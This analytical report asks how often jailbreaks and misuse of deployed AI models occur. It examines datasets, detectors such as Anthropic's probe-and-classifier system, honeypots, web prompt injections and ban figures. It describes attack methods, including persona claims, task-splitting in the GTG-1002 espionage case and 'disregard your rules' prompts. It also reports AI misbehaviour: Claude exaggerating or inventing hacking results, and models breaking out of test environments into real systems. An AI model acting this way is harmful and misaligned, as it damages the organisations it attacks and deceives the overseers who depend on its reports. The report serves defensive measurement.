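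CrowdStrike classifies the abuse as a takeover of model access and, when the thief deliberately runs up the bill, as "cost harvesting". The website PromptRiskDB reproduces a similar case from MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The entry groups the thieves' steps under headings such as credential access, discovery and impact. These labels are accurate, but anyone searching such sources for jailbreaks would have no reason to count the cases.

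Bills of $1 million are also hard to overlook, so the thefts that companies report may not be typical. Resellers have a reason to keep each victim's bill low. Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys*, from February 2025, describes services that spread their users over dozens or hundreds of stolen credentials. One that Sysdig examined held 55 keys for DeepSeek's models alone. In IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*, Sysdig strategist Crystal Morin said that a thief who used few tokens might go unseen, while one who used two billion a day might cause a visible spike.

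A spike is also harder to recognise if nobody knows what normal use looks like. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat-intelligence group, told the Financial Times that thieves can slip in unnoticed because companies are only beginning to work out how much they will use AI (summarised in LB.ua's *FT*, 2026). A victim that doesn't notice the theft may therefore have no incident of any kind to report.

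Researchers have continued to set up honeypots, but the newer ones measure different activity, and their totals reveal little about how often people jailbreak a working product. Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions in 40 days from December 2025 to January 2026, on a decoy that imitated poorly protected AI systems. By the end of January, Techzine reports, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign looking for servers that connect models to files and databases. Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *OllamaDrama*, imitated Ollama, a program for running models on your own machine. In 84 days they recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses. Most were automated searches for servers and the models on them, although some were prompt injections. The decoy had no model behind it, so it could record attempted prompt attacks but not successful ones.

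Some misuse of access does go through a company's public product. In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 513 open-source projects that turn the free access offered by chat sites and other AI products into a service that other software can call. They excluded cases in which the only offence was the content a user generated, so their total measures unauthorised access and includes no estimate of jailbreaks.

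One of their examples is Chipotlai Max, a project that the web company Vercel said turned Chipotle's customer-support chatbot into a back end for programming tools. Chipotle's spokeswoman had said that its assistant did not use generative AI, so either the two accounts conflict or the assistant had since changed. If Vercel was right, Chipotle was paying for strangers' programming help, which is misuse even if no one needed a jailbreak to get it.

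## How attacks are found, with stored records and without them

A company can look for a jailbreak while the model is still answering, or days or months later in a log. Live detection can stop the answer before the user sees it, and needs the text only during the exchange. Retrospective detection is too late to stop the answer, but it can compare several exchanges when each seemed harmless on its own.

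The garden furniture shop might use a filter that withholds any reply unrelated to furniture. The filter would work even if the shop stored nothing, so an organisation without logs can still detect some jailbreaks.

### A live detector, step by step

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a live detector that Anthropic built to stop jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The detector uses classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories, here harmful and harmless. Anthropic trained them on examples it generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what Claude may discuss.

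The earlier version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers used one classifier for the prompt and another for the response. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but attackers found ways around it. Some scattered a forbidden question through a long, harmless text and had the model reassemble it. Others had the model answer in code words, such as calling chemicals food flavourings. A classifier that received only the response could not detect that the flavourings were chemicals.

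The researchers therefore built an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the response together with the prompt. Paid attackers found 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries against the older design and 2 in 226,000 against the new one, about half the rate. But the exchange classifier took 50% more computation to run, so the researchers looked for a way to decide, with little computation, which exchanges needed it.

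The final system starts with a probe, a very simple detector that uses the model's own internal calculations. While Claude produces each token of an answer, it computes a long list of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here the a's are the activations, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. Claude computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. One odd word can produce a high score in a harmless answer, so the system uses a running average of the scores, which requires keeping only one number from one token to the next.

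If the average passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a stronger classifier, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for this task. It then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the final score is too high, the system blocks the answer. Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because each one only leads to a second check. The researchers kept the probe's score in the final decision because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes.

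Anthropic also paid people to attack the finished system (red-teaming). They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts, looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. Nobody found one. The best attack took 30 hours to develop and got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. This is good evidence that the system is hard to beat, but not that it is unbeatable. Experts outside the reward programme had found universal jailbreaks for an earlier two-stage version without the probe, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

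The furniture shop could not build this system itself, because Claude's customers do not receive its activations. It could instead run an ordinary text classifier on each prompt and reply, but it would have to define what counts as breaking its own rules.

Even a detector that runs without stored text needs stored text during development. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probes on about 7,000 saved exchanges from red-teaming and used logs to estimate how many hours the attackers spent. A deployer that keeps no conversations can buy and run a detector, but it will struggle to measure how many of its customers' jailbreaks the detector misses.

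### Why 0.05% is not a rate of attacks

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a "shadow deployment", which normally means a system scores traffic without acting on it. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the stronger classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

The flagged queries, one in 2,000 (0.05%), may include false alarms, such as a student's question about toxic gases, and they exclude any jailbreak that fooled both stages, so this figure is not the rate of jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues do not report how many of the flagged queries were real attacks. Anthropic's summary of the research describes the 0.05% as refusals "on harmless queries", which would make every one a false alarm, but the paper describes it as a share of all production traffic.

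The figure also depends on the detector. The paper reports that four systems aimed at the same subjects refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of production traffic. An earlier published version refused 0.38%, more than seven times the latest figure. The traffic was not identical, but better detectors are a more likely explanation than such a large fall in attacks. In some experiments, the researchers set the threshold so that a detector would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. A refusal rate set this way partly reflects how much inconvenience to users a company will accept.

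Finally, the system covers only weapons capable of mass casualties, so the 0.05% would not include sexual role-play, stolen discounts or free programming help, which account for many of the known attacks on deployed products. Estimating the number of true attacks from a detector's alarms also requires its error rates, which a later section discusses.

### Jailbreaks that resemble ordinary conversation

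Role-play is too common among innocent users for a detector to treat it as a sign of an attack. A novelist might ask for a scene in which a chemist teaches an apprentice to make poison, and an attacker might send the same request.

In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) tested whether attackers can be identified by unusually elaborate prompts. They analysed more than 2.2 million conversations from six public collections, including two from hacking conferences. They used software to score the text for toxicity, meaning abusive or otherwise offensive language, on a scale from 0 to 1. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user's and the assistant's text scored above 0.5, as an unsuccessful one if only the user's did, and as normal otherwise.

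They then compared the groups in a sample of 103,981 conversations on 12 measures of complexity, such as length, variety of vocabulary, readability and how far a computer could compress the text. For each comparison they calculated Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a randomly chosen message from the first group scores higher than one from the second, minus the chance that it scores lower. Zero means that neither group tends to score higher, and 1 or −1 means that the groups do not overlap.

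The average over 36 comparisons was 0.016. Only three comparisons exceeded 0.15 in either direction, so large differences were not cancelling out in the average. The largest was 0.20, for length. Ignoring ties, if one message were drawn at random from each group, the message from the same group would be longer about 60 times in 100, so a detector that relied on length would be wrong too often to be useful.

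Creo and colleagues conclude that people who write jailbreaks have reached a practical limit on how complex their attacks get, and that the common view of an escalating arms race is wrong. Their definition of a jailbreak makes this conclusion doubtful. It ignores the user's intent, so a violent story that broke no rules could count as a successful jailbreak, while an attacker who politely claimed to be a licensed tester would probably land in the normal group. The most sophisticated attackers have good reason to avoid offensive language, so the study may have left out the attacks that would have shown an arms race. Attacks misclassified as normal would also make the two groups look more alike than they are.

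The study does give a good reason not to rely on length or vocabulary to find jailbreaks, though it did not test detectors that classify text by its meaning. For fiction, the response is usually better evidence than the prompt. If the chemist's lesson in the novel contains exact quantities and temperatures, the model has probably given away something it should have withheld. An exchange classifier or a person with a content log can take the response into account.

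The model's response is less useful for identifying an attack when the user claims a profession. Security firms pay people to break into computer systems with the owner's permission, and those people use AI models for the work. A real tester and a thief might make the same request and get the same answer. To tell them apart, somebody has to look at the account's other activity or check the claim outside the conversation.

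### GTG-1002 and the claim to be a security tester

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation run through Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

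Claude's training should have led it to refuse this work, so the operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and to be using Claude for defensive testing. This was a persona-based attack in which the user, more than the model, played a role. The group's software also split each break-in into small technical jobs that looked legitimate in isolation, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

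According to the report, "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection", although the role-play had hidden the operation long enough for the group to launch it. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, at several operations per second. A metadata log could have shown this volume and speed. Anthropic does not say which signal led to the detection or how long the group had been active by then.

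The investigation took another ten days. Staff worked out how far the operation extended, banned accounts as they found them and notified affected organisations. They used Claude to analyse the large amount of data. They could hardly have reconstructed the operation if Anthropic had discarded each exchange after checking it.

Anthropic developed the model and ran the product, so its staff did not have to ask a deployer for records. It also has a team that only investigates misuse. A small company with equally complete logs would be much less likely to uncover a campaign like this one.

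### What stored records make possible

The GTG-1002 case depended on linking requests that looked harmless separately. OpenAI described a similar approach to misuse of ChatGPT in a report quoted by Gizmodo, saying it focuses on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions".

Linking requests by account is the simplest method, but attackers can use more than one account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties, media and think-tanks for a month, using only stolen access keys. The attacker's software switched between the keys so that its traffic blended in with their owners' traffic. An investigator looking at one key would have found a real customer's normal requests mixed with a fraction of the attack. To find the rest, a provider has to compare traffic from several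 customers, which no single customer can do.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, a monitoring system meant to link related interactions without giving staff access to the text. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing checks for zero-retention customers evaluate each interaction individually. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI would receive only a narrowly defined safety signal from the new system. OpenAI was still testing it with early customers at the time, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* said the company planned to publish a technical paper in September. If the system works as described, a provider could notice a campaign like GTG-1002 without its staff reading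 anyone's conversations, but someone would still need the text to confirm what had happened.

Stored text also lets a company search for attacks it did not know about when they happened. Suppose the furniture shop learns in March that customers of another retailer have been getting discounts by pretending to train new sales staff. If it has February's conversations, it can search them for the same trick. A live detector updated in March will catch only new attempts.

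Confirming that a jailbreak succeeded usually requires the model's response as well as the prompt. The GTG-1002 transcripts could show that Claude had agreed to help with break-ins, so the jailbreak had succeeded. They were less reliable about whether the break-ins had worked. Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. The investigation validated only "a handful of successful intrusions" among the roughly 30 targets. A content log is good evidence of what a model wrote, but the model's claims about other computer systems need to be checked against those systems.

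### Stored records that nobody had searched

An organisation can have complete records of an incident and still not know about it. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. The earliest incidents happened in April.

These incidents matter here only because of how Anthropic found them. They were not jailbreaks, because no user had tricked Claude into breaking its rules. Anthropic and a testing company, Irregular, had set Claude exercises in which it had to break into fictional targets. They had told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

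Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic began searching its stored test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic was looking for signs that Claude had done something similar. Once staff knew what to look for, they found suspicious transcripts on the first day and had identified all three incidents by the second, using evidence that had been available since April.

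The search covered 141,006 test runs, six of which were involved in the incidents. A reviewer who read 1,000 of those runs, picked at random, would have had about a 4% chance of seeing even one of the six, so occasional spot checks would probably have missed them. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and that both companies could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

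Anthropic had managed to reach two of the affected organisations by the time of its announcement, and neither had noticed the break-in. If Anthropic had deleted the transcripts after 30 days, it could not have found the April incidents in July.

Customer conversations are harder to search than these transcripts were. Test runs contain few private details, and Anthropic knew what each test had asked Claude to do. A deployer searching its customers' messages has to consider their privacy and may have no clear idea what a suspicious conversation looks like. An ordinary company is at least as likely as an AI developer to leave its logs unsearched.

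One company checked its own records only after another company's public disclosure prompted it to. If organisations rarely disclose jailbreaks, others have fewer reasons to search for them and know less about what to search for. Companies could therefore notice fewer attacks, even where their logs are complete.

### Attacks that users made public

Some of the best-known failures of customer-service assistants became public because the users who caused them posted screenshots. In December 2023, the visitor who got the Chevrolet dealership's assistant to agree to the one-dollar sale shared the conversation on X, and other people went to the site to try their own tricks.

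A month later, a customer of the delivery company DPD could not get useful information about a missing parcel from its chatbot. He asked it to disregard its rules and swear at him, which it did, and to write a poem about how useless it was. His screenshots spread widely. DPD switched off the AI part of the chatbot and said that an error had occurred after a system update.

A company that learns of an attack in this way needs content logs only to check the screenshots and look for imitators. Both cases involved assistants from 2023 and early 2024, so they are poor evidence of how easy it is to jailbreak a current one.

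As with the stolen Bedrock keys, a company might record a jailbreak like DPD's as something else. DPD's customer had deliberately told the chatbot to ignore its rules, but a company that blamed a faulty update might file the exchange as a software error.

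## How often attacks appear in conversations that can be observed

Companies that run AI models hold the largest collections of real conversations, but they seldom let outsiders study them. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to competition and the proprietary nature of the data. Researchers have therefore counted attacks in prompts that people post online, on free chat sites that record their users with permission, and on public web pages. Security vendors and providers also publish some figures. None of these sources gives the share of conversations with a current customer-service assistant that contain a jailbreak, although one gives a rough idea for an older, general-purpose chatbot.

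### Prompts that people posted online

Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts between December 2022 and December 2023 from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. Of these prompts, 1,405 (9.3%) were jailbreaks. This percentage depends heavily on the choice of sources. Five of them, including a forum and a website devoted to jailbreaks, supplied only jailbreaks. Without those five, the share falls to 5.7%. On AIPRM, a browser extension with a library of ready-made prompts, it was only 0.6%.

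Choosing different sources would still not make this a share of what people send to chatbots. A customer who asks the garden furniture shop's assistant about a late delivery has no reason to post the question on Reddit, but somebody who has found a working jailbreak may want to show it off. The collection also doesn't record how often people used each prompt, so thousands may have copied one that is listed alongside another nobody tried.

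Of the 7,308 accounts that shared prompts, 803 had shared at least one jailbreak, and 632 of those had done so only once. These figures count only people who wrote or shared jailbreaks, and the number who used them could be far larger.

Posted prompts are better evidence of which methods attackers like. One of the Reddit tags that Shen and colleagues used to find jailbreaks was "Bypass & Personas", so forum members evidently associated the two. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) describes a red-teaming challenge in which impersonation and fictional scenarios appeared in 696 adversarial dialogues, or 51% of the total. But the participants had been invited to attack a model, so researchers need conversations from outside contests to find out how often ordinary users try persona-based attacks.

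### Seven persona prompts in a million conversations

For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues offered free access to the models behind ChatGPT through two chatbots on Hugging Face. Users needed no account, but had to agree twice that the researchers could collect and publish their conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024, this produced 1,039,785 public conversations from 204,736 IP addresses.

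Many of the jailbreaks in these conversations were exact copies of prompts circulating online. Zhao and colleagues counted how often each of the seven most prominent prompts appeared. The one they print in full replaces ChatGPT with a character that supposedly has no restrictions, and the names of the others suggest similar roles.

| Prompt | Times sent | Users | Times sent per user | Share of responses flagged |
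|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 18.5 | 62% |
| Do Anything Now | 2,337 | 531 | 4.4 | 16% |
| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 5.7 | 68% |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 | 10.0 | 66% |
| 4chan user | 408 | 56 | 7.3 | 61% |
| Alphabreak | 356 | 72 | 4.9 | 38% |
| JailMommy | 274 | 45 | 6.1 | 71% |

Together the seven prompts appear 9,845 times. They account for 0.95% of all conversations if each appearance was in a different conversation, and less if users repeated a prompt within a conversation. Between 531 and 1,297 users sent at least one of the prompts. The count is 531 if all of them sent Do Anything Now, and 1,297 if nobody sent more than one of the prompts. That range is 0.26% to 0.63% of the internet addresses, which are only a rough count of people.

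These figures come closest to measuring how common persona-based attacks are in a large body of real conversations. They cover only attempts with seven known prompts, so they leave out anyone who wrote their own or used a less popular one. The table also shows that counting users gives a different result from counting attempts. More people sent Do Anything Now than any other prompt, but Narotica appears far more often because its users sent it about 18 times each.

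The last column is a less reliable measure of success. Zhao and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if either of two detectors flagged the response as toxic, which happened about 52% of the time across the seven prompts. Judging by their names, several of the prompts ask for sexual content, which the detectors were built to recognise. Do Anything Now can precede any request. If it produced polite, clear instructions for committing fraud, the detectors might well not have flagged them, so its 16% success rate may be too low.

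The detectors also often disagreed. Together they flagged 10.5% of users' messages, but they agreed on only 3.7%. The researchers read examples that only one detector had flagged and found that most were toxic, so each detector missed many toxic messages. The 10.5% is also not a rate of attacks, because about 89% of the users' messages that OpenAI's detector flagged were sexual, and people can ask for sexual content without trying to trick the model.

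WildChat's users were not typical of the public. Zhao and colleagues note that many probably worked in IT, that people had shared the site's address on Reddit, and that anonymity may have attracted users with requests they would avoid making elsewhere. All of this could have raised the number of attacks. Recording conversations publicly may have lowered it by deterring people who wanted to keep a jailbreak secret. The site was also a general chatbot that did not handle orders or discounts, so it offers little guidance on how shoppers behave.

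About three-quarters of the conversations were with versions of GPT-3.5. After OpenAI updated its models on 27 June 2023, the share of toxic responses fell sharply. Creo and colleagues, who analysed the same conversations by month, found that the toxicity of users' messages stayed about the same. If toxicity tracked jailbreaks, this would mean that people kept attempting them at about the same rate but succeeded less often.

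Researchers still rely on these old conversations. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), a study of how people form habits with chatbots, uses WildChat as its main source and calls it a cornerstone.

### Offensive requests counted as attacks

The other large collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, contains one million conversations from April to August 2023 on a free website where people could talk to 25 models and compare their answers. Zheng and colleagues counted a jailbreak attempt if OpenAI's detector flagged any user message in a conversation, and a success if it flagged any response. By this test, 368 of the 7,304 conversations with GPT-4 (5.0%) contained an attempt and 109 (1.5%) contained a success.

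Like Creo and colleagues' toxicity scores, this test counts users who merely insult the model and misses polite attackers. The word "success" is also misleading for some of the models. Vicuna-13B produced flagged responses in 13,463 conversations, but it is an open model without safety measures, so users had no safeguards to break.

The rate of attempts also varied nearly tenfold between models on the same website, from 2.3% of conversations with GPT-3.5-Turbo to 22.8% with Vicuna-33B. An attempt depends only on what the user wrote, so the difference probably reflects who chose each model and how often they repeated their prompts. Zheng and colleagues did not remove duplicate prompts from these counts, and they suspected that scripts had submitted some conversations in batches. A few persistent users could therefore have produced much of the 22.8%.

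LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat make up 89% of Creo and colleagues' larger collection of 2.2 million conversations, so it is not an independent check on those two datasets. A further 90,665 conversations come from ShareGPT, a site that encouraged people to share their "wildest" exchanges, and 78,449 come from red-teaming events at the hacking conference DEF CON. The remaining 65,143 come from a second edition of Open Assistant. Creo and colleagues class these last ones as conversations with the general public, although Zhao and colleagues describe Open Assistant's prompts as crowdsourced.

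Using toxicity scores, Creo and colleagues labelled 1.6% of the conversations (36,288) as successful jailbreaks and 3.3% (73,941) as unsuccessful ones. They also read a sample from ShareGPT and the two events at the DEF CON hacking conference, and found that most of the conversations were not jailbreak attempts. Many users were asking general-knowledge questions or trying out what the system could do.

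### One in five attempts on deployed applications

In 2024, Pillar Security published figures based on traffic to more than 2,000 AI applications that companies were running, 57.6% of which were customer-support chatbots. According to SC Media, one jailbreak attempt in five got past the model's safeguards. The average attack took 42 seconds and five exchanges with the model, and 90% of successful attacks leaked sensitive data.

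"One in five" is the share of attempts that succeeded. Calculating prevalence from it would also require the number of attempts and the total number of conversations, and SC Media gives neither. If the furniture shop had 10,000 conversations a month, a 20% success rate would mean two jailbreaks if ten conversations contained an attempt, and 200 if 1,000 did. Pillar's later honeypot count can't be used to estimate prevalence either, because a decoy has no ordinary customers to compare the attackers with.

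Customer-service applications received 25% of all attacks, the largest share of any group, possibly because there were more of them to attack. If this group is roughly the same as the support chatbots that made up 57.6% of applications, the average support chatbot received less than half as many attacks as the average application.

The most common method Pillar saw was telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions, followed by forceful claims of authority and encoded requests. Users also asked chatbots to take on another persona, but this was not among the top three methods. Someone attacking a shop's assistant may only want to get around the shop's own instructions, which does not require an elaborate persona. Persona-based attacks may therefore be a smaller part of the problem for deployers than the collections of posted prompts suggest.

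Pillar sells protection against these attacks and drew its figures from its own telemetry, and SC Media does not explain how Pillar decided that an attempt had succeeded. The way success is judged can greatly change the measured rate. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three open models and scored the responses in several ways. Attacks written in less widely used languages had a 96.0% success rate under keyword matching, which typically checks for refusal phrases, but only 2.7% when another model assessed the content of the responses. Keyword matching could easily count a useless answer in another language as a success.

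In a separate experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent forbidden requests without any jailbreak and sampled 100 responses to each. The success rate was 100% by keyword matching and 50% by the stricter method. The number of successes therefore also depends on whether repeated responses to a request are counted as separate attempts or as one.

### Instructions hidden in web pages

Researchers can measure indirect prompt injection without seeing any conversations, because some of the hidden instructions are on public websites. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion pages from an October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The search covered 3,963 phrases typical of such attacks and found 27,860 matches. When the researchers checked the matches, fewer than half were instructions to an AI system, because tutorials,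 code examples and news articles about prompt injection also contain the phrases.

The 12,075 confirmed injections were on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. Site operators had placed 81% of the injections, often to disrupt or turn away AI systems that read their pages. The most common type was an instruction to return random numbers. Only 220 injections, on 81 sites, were in comments or other posts by visitors, the category closest to a planted review on the furniture shop's website.

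To estimate how many of these attempts would succeed, Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models processed affected pages. The models followed the hidden instructions in at most 8% of trials, with the highest rate among smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the models could see the page's structure, such as which text was a heading or a comment, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%.

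In April 2026, Google published its own search of Common Crawl for prompt injections. It searched for known phrases, used its Gemini model to judge the intent behind them and had people review the results. Most of the injections were pranks, business promotion, guidance for AI summaries or text meant to keep AI systems away. Google found a small number that aimed to steal data and several that tried to delete files, but considered them crude. The number of injections it classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the underlying counts, so this could be a rise from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300.

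Both searches looked for known wording in the same archive, so they probably missed many of the same attacks. Common Crawl leaves out most social media, and neither search covered private emails or documents. The results also don't show how often assistants came across an injection, because a hidden instruction counts the same no matter how often assistants read the page, if at all.

### Flags and bans at Anthropic

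If Claude Fable 5's safeguards flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes an early figure from Anthropic's June 2026 launch announcement, which said that more than 95% of sessions involved no such fallback.

This share can't be compared with the much smaller 0.05% of queries that Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ flagged in an earlier test, because it counts sessions, which may contain many queries. The two figures also cover different subjects. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5's safeguards are meant to stop everyday coders from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biological capabilities.

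The safeguards respond to the subject of a request as well as to signs of an attack. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test of expert knowledge whose questions were not written as jailbreaks. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while the company refined classifiers meant to restrict work on developing advanced AI. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page, teams whose legitimate work is affected by the newer model's safeguards can apply to have them adjusted.

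Like the 0.05%, the under-5% figure therefore includes false alarms and leaves out jailbreaks that got past the safeguards, so the true share of sessions with a jailbreak could be lower or higher.

The number of banned accounts is even harder to interpret. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub, a web page of enforcement figures, that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. It reported banning 1.45 million in the second half of 2025, 690,000 in the first half of 2025, and 1.1 million in the second half of 2024.

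Anthropic does not report what the account holders had done, so the eightfold rise in six months may not reflect a surge in abuse. The 2025 editions covered only breaches of the Usage Policy, which sets out what people may do with Claude. The 2026 editions also cover breaches of the terms of service and of the policy on supported regions. Someone who used Claude from a country where it is not available could be counted without having sent a harmful prompt. One person can also open many accounts, and Anthropic does not give the total number of accounts, which is needed to calculate a share.

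Appeals suggest that the mix of bans has also changed. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic reversed about 3% of the bans that users appealed. A year later, it reversed about 11% (42,000 of 398,000). Either Anthropic made more mistakes or the users who appealed had stronger cases.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes serious misuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026 in much more detail. It presents selected cases and assesses how much AI increased the speed, scale and depth of each operation. These cases help show how attackers work, but because they were selected, they cannot show how common such misuse is.

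### What users say they have tried

A survey can ask people about conversations that nobody else can see. For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), Grosse and Ebert screened a nearly representative sample of 3,270 UK adults in June and July 2024, then questioned 906 who used chatbots such as ChatGPT at least once a week. Without using the word "jailbreak", they asked whether a chatbot had ever refused a task and, if so, whether the person had tried to make it produce the output anyway.

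Of the 906 regular users, 231 said they had (25%, or 28% of those who answered the question about refusals). About half of the 231 had done so more than once. They gave entertainment, testing the chatbot's limits and getting specific information as reasons about equally often.

This definition is much broader than the usual meaning of a jailbreak. One participant had been writing a book with a gory scene, and another knew that the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request. Trying again after a mistaken refusal is normal, and many of these people may never have obtained anything the model should have withheld. The survey could also miss people who began with a jailbreak and never saw a refusal, or who did not want to admit what they had done.

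### How the measurements compare

| Source | Period | Unit counted | How an attack was identified | Result | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Dec 2022–Dec 2023 | Posted prompts | Users' tags and manual review | 1,405 of 15,140 were jailbreaks (9.3%) | Some sources held only jailbreaks |
| Zhao and colleagues, attempts | Apr 2023–May 2024 | Internet addresses | Seven known prompts | 0.26% to 0.63% | Anonymous free site; other prompts missed |
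| Zhao and colleagues, successes | Apr 2023–May 2024 | Uses of the seven prompts | Toxic response | About 52% | Polite but harmful answers missed |
| Zheng and colleagues, attempts | Apr–Aug 2023 | Conversations with GPT-4 | Flagged user message | 368 of 7,304 (5.0%) | Plain offensive messages included |
| Zheng and colleagues, successes | Apr–Aug 2023 | Conversations with GPT-4 | Flagged response | 109 of 7,304 (1.5%) | Same detector, which misses harmful text |
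| Creo and colleagues | Mostly 2023–24 | Conversations | Toxic user message | 5.0%, including 1.6% labelled successful | Mostly the two collections above |
| Pillar, reported by SC Media | 2024 | Attempts | Vendor's telemetry | One in five succeeded | Number of conversations missing |
| Grosse and Ebert | Jun–Jul 2024 | Weekly chatbot users | Their own account | 231 of 906 had ever tried (25%) | Any new try after a refusal included |
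| Khodayari and colleagues | Oct 2025 | Web pages | Known phrases and manual review | 8 per million | Unusual wording missed |
| Google | Nov 2025–Feb 2026 | Malicious detections on the web | Known phrases, Gemini and manual review | Up 32% | No absolute numbers |
| Anthropic, quoted by Interconnects | June 2026 | Fable 5 sessions | Safeguards for certain subjects | Under 5% had a fallback | Harmless questions included, successful jailbreaks missed |
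| Anthropic | Jan–Jun 2026 | Accounts | Any breach of its policies or terms | 11.4 million banned | No breakdown by reason |

Three of these results are close to 5%, but they do not confirm one another. Zheng et al. and Creo et al. both measured offensive language, and the larger of their two collections contains the smaller. The Fable 5 figure mainly reflects how often people asked about computer security and biology.

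Only Zhao and colleagues' count of attempts measures how common recognisable jailbreaks are, and it covers seven prompts on one site that used models from 2023 and early 2024. In the survey, a quarter of regular users said they had tried to get around a refusal. The two results can differ because the survey used a broader definition and because one person has many conversations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people each have 200 conversations with a chatbot, and that 250 of those people each try a jailbreak in two conversations. A quarter of the users have then tried one, but only 500 of the 200,000 conversations, or 0.25%, contain an attempt.

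The furniture shop could not safely use either percentage to estimate its own rate of attacks. Most of its customers write once or twice about an order, and few are testing what an AI model will refuse to do. Those who do attack the assistant may be trying to get an 80% discount, and none of the toxicity detectors would flag that request.

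## Estimating the true number of attacks from inside an organisation

Even if the garden furniture shop logged every conversation with its assistant, it would have to estimate how many contained an attack. Nobody at the shop has time to read a million conversations, and a detector that checks them all will make mistakes. All figures about the shop are invented for illustration.

### Why most alarms can be false

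A detector's sensitivity is the share of attacks that it flags. Its specificity is the share of harmless conversations that it does not flag. Its positive predictive value is the share of flagged conversations that contain an attack. This value depends on how common attacks are as well as on the detector.

Suppose customers have 1,000,000 conversations with the assistant in a year, and 1,000 of those conversations contain an attack. The detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.5%.

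| Conversations (invented) | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an attack | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |
| Total | 5,795 | 994,205 | 1,000,000 |

Only 800 of the 5,795 flagged conversations contain an attack, a positive predictive value of 13.8%. The detector wrongly flags only one in 200 harmless conversations, but harmless conversations outnumber attacks 999 to 1. If the shop reported every flagged conversation as an attack, it would overstate the number of attacks almost sixfold.

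If half of the conversations in a test were attacks, more than 99% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. A vendor could truthfully advertise that result, but the shop could not use it to predict how many of its own alarms would be correct.

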